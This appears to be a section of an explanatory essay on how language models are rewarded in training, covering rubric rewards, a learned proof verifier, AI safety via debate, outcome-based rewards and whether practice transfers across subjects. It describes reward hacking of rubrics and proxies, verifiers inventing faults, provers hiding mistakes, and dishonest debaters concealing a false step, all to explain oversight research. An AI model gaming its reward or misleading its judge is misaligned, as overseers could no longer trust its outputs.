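The most common way to extend the loop is to replace a judge's overall impression with a **rubric**, a list of specific criteria for one question. A language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this formula, in which every criterion has a weight and some describe faults:

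reward = (weights of the good criteria met + weights of the faults avoided) / total of all the weights

Say someone asks whether they can stop taking their blood pressure tablets because they feel fine. With invented weights, the marking might go like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Blank answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says not to stop without asking a doctor | 5 | Yes | No | No |
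| Explains that high blood pressure often has no symptoms | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Fault: suggests a new dose without knowing the patient's history | 4 | No | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.92** | **0.31** | **0.31** |

Answer B earns 4 of the 13 points for what it gets right, and the blank answer earns the same 4 points by avoiding the fault. Whoever chose the weights has therefore made a medical and moral judgment, perhaps without noticing, that useless advice is as bad as risky advice.

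*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write the rubrics. The model receives the question and a reference answer, and sorts its criteria into Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall. The instructions describe the reference as ideal but possibly incomplete, so the rubric can credit good points that the reference omits. On HealthBench, a medical test, training with the best version of the method produced scores up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's single overall score. But HealthBench also marks answers with rubrics, written by doctors, so the gain partly reflects practice at being marked this way.

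Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which combining rubric rewards with verifiable rewards worked better than using either alone. In other work it covers, rubrics penalised bad steps in mathematical reasoning that a right-or-wrong reward would not have penalised. For open-ended questions, the QuRL method builds a separate rubric for each question from material on the web.

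Rubrics now support a large industry. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, a LessWrong post, invertedpassion (2026) describes companies that hire experts to turn their jobs into training exercises. For a cross-border leveraged buyout, for example, the expert would supply company documents, spreadsheets and the criteria for success. The post puts the industry at $10 billion and says that leading laboratories buy these exercises by the thousand.

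A rubric makes a disagreement explicit, but the person who writes it still decides the outcome. An answer that meets every criterion gets the top score of 1, and a brilliant observation that nobody thought to list adds nothing to it. Silver and Sutton's objection to prejudgement also fully applies. An expert writing a rubric for a research plan can require a control group, but cannot require the plan to pick the hypothesis that turns out to be true.

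A model trained on experts' criteria could still outperform individual experts, because experts do not meet their own criteria every time. If a good doctor covers 80% of what a panel of specialists would want in an answer, and a model learns to cover 98%, the model gives better advice by the specialists' own standard. That improvement would be useful, and it resembles that of the chess models that outplayed their teachers by making fewer mistakes. It probably has the same limit, because the model receives no reward for anything the whole panel overlooked.

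All of this assumes that the judging model applies the criteria correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* checks this on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions by comparing the judge's verdicts with the majority vote of a panel of other models. The majority can also be wrong when panel members make the same mistake, as Zhou found with school mathematics.

### Can a model learn to mark proofs?

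A proof in ordinary prose sits between mathematics with an answer key and an essay. Mathematicians nearly always agree in the end on whether it is valid, but no program can check it. DeepSeek left such proofs out of R1-Zero's training for this reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, published in November 2025, its researchers trained a model to do the checking:

1. Experts gave each of a collection of proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for a fatal flaw. A *verifier* learned to describe the problems in a proof and then give the same score as the experts.
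2. A verifier can reach the right score by inventing faults in a bad proof. A second model therefore checked whether the faults were real, and the verifier lost reward if they were not.
3. A *prover* trained to write proofs that the verifier scored highly. It also had to mark its own work, and about a quarter of its reward depended on marking it honestly. Admitting a mistake therefore paid better than hiding one.
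4. As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot. The researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times, kept the faults that survived checking, and used the results to train the verifier further. By the last rounds this had replaced the human markers.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Using a lot of computation on each problem, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the top human score was 90.

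This is probably the best evidence so far that a learned judge can support sustained improvement. Unlike the self-approving models in the last section, the verifier began with verdicts from outside and had a separate check on its reasons. The fourth step matters most for passing human level, because the verifier learned from many examinations of a proof to give a better verdict in a single examination, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its search.

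It is much less clear that the method would work for essays than for proofs. The errors in a proof exist whether or not anyone finds them, so more checking finds more real errors. If 64 readings of an essay turn up 64 complaints, there may be no fact about which of them are correct.

### Debate

Even where a right answer exists, it may be too hard for people to judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a game for this case in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of a model defend different answers, taking turns to make short statements. A person reads the exchange and picks a winner, who gets +1 while the loser gets −1. As in Go, each player faces a well-matched opponent with opposed interests, so the model can train by self-play.

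Go also helps to explain why a weak judge might be enough. A judge who can count the points on a finished board but doesn't know how to play couldn't tell whether Black is winning in the middle of a game. But if two perfect players finish the game from that position, the judge only has to count. Similarly, in a debate, each debater attacks the weakest part of the other's last statement until the dispute comes down to something the judge can check. One debater might recommend a holiday in Bali, the other might object that the passport won't arrive in time, and the first might answer that an express service takes two weeks. The judge then only has to check how long the express service takes.

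Irving and colleagues state this as a mathematical result. A judge who can quickly check a single written argument can settle any problem in the class NP. If two perfect debaters argue before the same judge, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a far larger class.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. Two debaters, who saw the whole picture, took turns choosing those pixels, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the six pixels were chosen at random.

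Experiments with language models have been encouraging in a narrower setting. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60% without a debate, and model judges 76%, up from 48%. Arnesen, Rein and Michael then trained debaters by self-play on the same type of question, and judges became modestly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested a wider range of tasks and found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When everyone had the same information, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

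The main theoretical worry is that a dishonest debater may give an argument with a hundred steps, one of which is false, and neither debater can find the false step. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't show where the argument fails. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other states how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win, provided that the answer does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. It is unclear whether ordinary arguments meet that condition.

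Debate between models does little to help evaluate an essay, because the reader still has to judge by taste, however persuasive the models are. Debate might reveal that a research plan's sample is too small or that the experiment has already been done, but it can't show what a new experiment will find. It also can't supply the missing result when medical advice depends on a trial nobody has run.

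### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton propose basing rewards on measured outcomes instead of judges' opinions. An agent that teaches Spanish could take its reward from the student's exam results, and a fitness assistant from the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. Such agents would learn over months or years, in what the essay calls *streams* of experience, whereas today's chatbots typically carry little or nothing from one conversation to the next.

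No single measurement captures a goal such as "improve my fitness", so Silver and Sutton suggest learning at two levels. In a simple version, the agent would choose its actions to maximise:

reward = w₁ × (fall in resting heart rate) + w₂ × (extra sleep) + w₃ × (extra steps)

Meanwhile, the system would adjust the weights, w₁ to w₃, to make the user more satisfied. If the user complained of exhaustion, it might lower the weight on steps and raise the weight on sleep. A few comments from the user could thus direct a great deal of automatic learning.

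*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post, objects that the essay leaves out the hard part, which is working out which observations should become rewards, how their meaning changes with context, and which should take priority when two conflict. The two-level scheme also puts the user's satisfaction back at the top level, so the approval problem returns there, although the user now reports on consequences instead of guessing at them.

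A measurement from the real world can still be a bad stand-in for the goal. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo and found that more patients died on the drugs. An agent rewarded for suppressing irregular heartbeats would have kept prescribing the drugs. Silver and Sutton's list of possible reward signals includes profit and "likes", which have well-known faults as measures of what is good for people.

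"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that a reward function doesn't have to be right the first time. People set imperfect targets for one another and change them when they notice somebody gaming them, and a reward function could likewise be changed at the first signs of human concern. The paper admits that this guarantees nothing. It also works only if the harm shows up in time. Some heart drugs stopped irregular heartbeats at once, but it took a controlled trial to detect that they were causing extra deaths.

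So outcome rewards remove prejudgement but delay the feedback. Yang and colleagues list environment-based rewards such as program execution, formal proof, game results and observable changes of state. Most of these come from inside a computer, where results are quick. Silver and Sutton accept that drug trials will stay slow, and they see this as a possible safety benefit because it may naturally limit the pace of AI self-improvement.

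### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

These problems may not need solving if a model that learns to reason in mathematics also reasons better about subjects such as blood pressure. Some of the habits it learns, such as checking a calculation or dropping an approach that isn't working, should be useful on any task, whether a contest problem or a research plan. Open-ended tasks also have parts that can be checked, such as the dose in a prescription or the figures in an essay.

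The evidence is patchy. Absolute Zero's model practised only on code and improved at mathematics, but software can check answers in both. SPADE's gains came mostly on puzzles like those it had trained on. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained only on tasks with checkable answers, did very well in mathematics but far worse than R1 on general requests. R1-Zero's hard-to-read writing must explain part of that gap, but the gap also suggests that reasoning skill alone does not produce a good general assistant.

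In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics did not improve similarly in other areas. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone in two ways. The version trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved its other abilities, while the version trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at them. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks therefore seems to harm other abilities less than imitation does, and sometimes improves them. This evidence falls well short of showing that it leads to superhuman medical advice.

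Recent measurements of progress don't answer this question either. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as before October 2025. Critics said that heavy redactions made the finding hard to assess and that Anthropic's spending on computing had grown even faster. Even if the finding is right, it covers only tasks for which somebody has already said what counts as success.

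To measure transfer to essays or research plans, researchers first have to decide how to grade them. A study that uses a language model as the judge may end up measuring which model writes in the style the judge prefers.

### The dispute over the general route

David Silver has made the largest bet on learning from experience. His company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Silver considers large language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*).

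The best argument for this view is historical, and comes from Silver and Sutton's essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". A system trained 5,000 years ago on human thoughts and expert answers might have explained a physical problem by appealing to spirits. A thousand years ago it might have appealed to God, and 300 years ago to Newton's laws. The experts of the time would have approved each answer. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions and testing them against the world. Silver and Sutton argue that a model that cannot do the same will become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

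Critics agree that experiments matter, but object that a system needs human text before it can learn from them. A system that began by writing random text would hardly ever produce a working experiment. AlphaStar, which Silver worked on, needed human games to get started. AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's favourite example, was also trained on about 100,000 human proofs before it generated 100 million of its own. Their essay allows a role for human data, so the disagreement is partly about how much of it to keep and how soon a system can stop relying on it.

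Most laboratories keep all of it and add reinforcement learning on top. Their best argument is that this already works across a very wide range of subjects. No system that learned from experience alone can discuss road pricing, and a laboratory that wants better advice about buyouts can buy a thousand exercises and have a better model within months. The Decoder notes that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, think language models can still improve a great deal. Silver's side can answer that every such exercise contains an expert's idea of a good buyout, so the training builds in human prejudgement on a large scale. That hardly matters for a company that wants to match its best employees, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the same training will take a model far beyond them.

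The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports that Karpathy calls reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, and considers them badly suited to teaching intellectual problem solving. He thinks people learn in far more efficient ways that nobody has yet invented for machines. For example, a student who fails an exam works out what went wrong and remembers the lesson, rather than just becoming less likely to write each sentence of the failed answers. One idea he mentions is "system prompt learning", in which a model would store lessons as text and leave its parameters unchanged.

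Reinforcement learning has kept working, most strikingly on mathematics problems, which is consistent with Karpathy's position. He expects this kind of training to keep growing, prefers it to imitation, and sees promise in environments where models act and see the consequences. The successes also come mainly from subjects where answers can be checked reliably, and there he has the least reason to distrust the reward. His alternative also has a gap, because a model must be able to tell that an essay is bad before it can write itself a lesson about it.

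*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence and treats them as compatible: scaling up current models, finding new kinds of AI, coordinating large numbers of agents, and having AI systems improve their successors. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian news summary, reports that AlphaZero appears under the fourth route, as a system that reached superhuman play by learning from its own experience. According to the summary, researchers have not agreed on whether extending current designs can fix their weaknesses, such as a limited ability to keep learning and to create new concepts.

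According to Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, Genewein's essay stresses that self-improvement can stall when evaluation methods are not reliable enough. This concern applies to all the tasks in this section. A laboratory can find out overnight whether a new training method has made a model better at contest mathematics. Testing whether it has made the model better at preventing strokes would take thousands of patients and several years, and by then the laboratory would have replaced the model many times.
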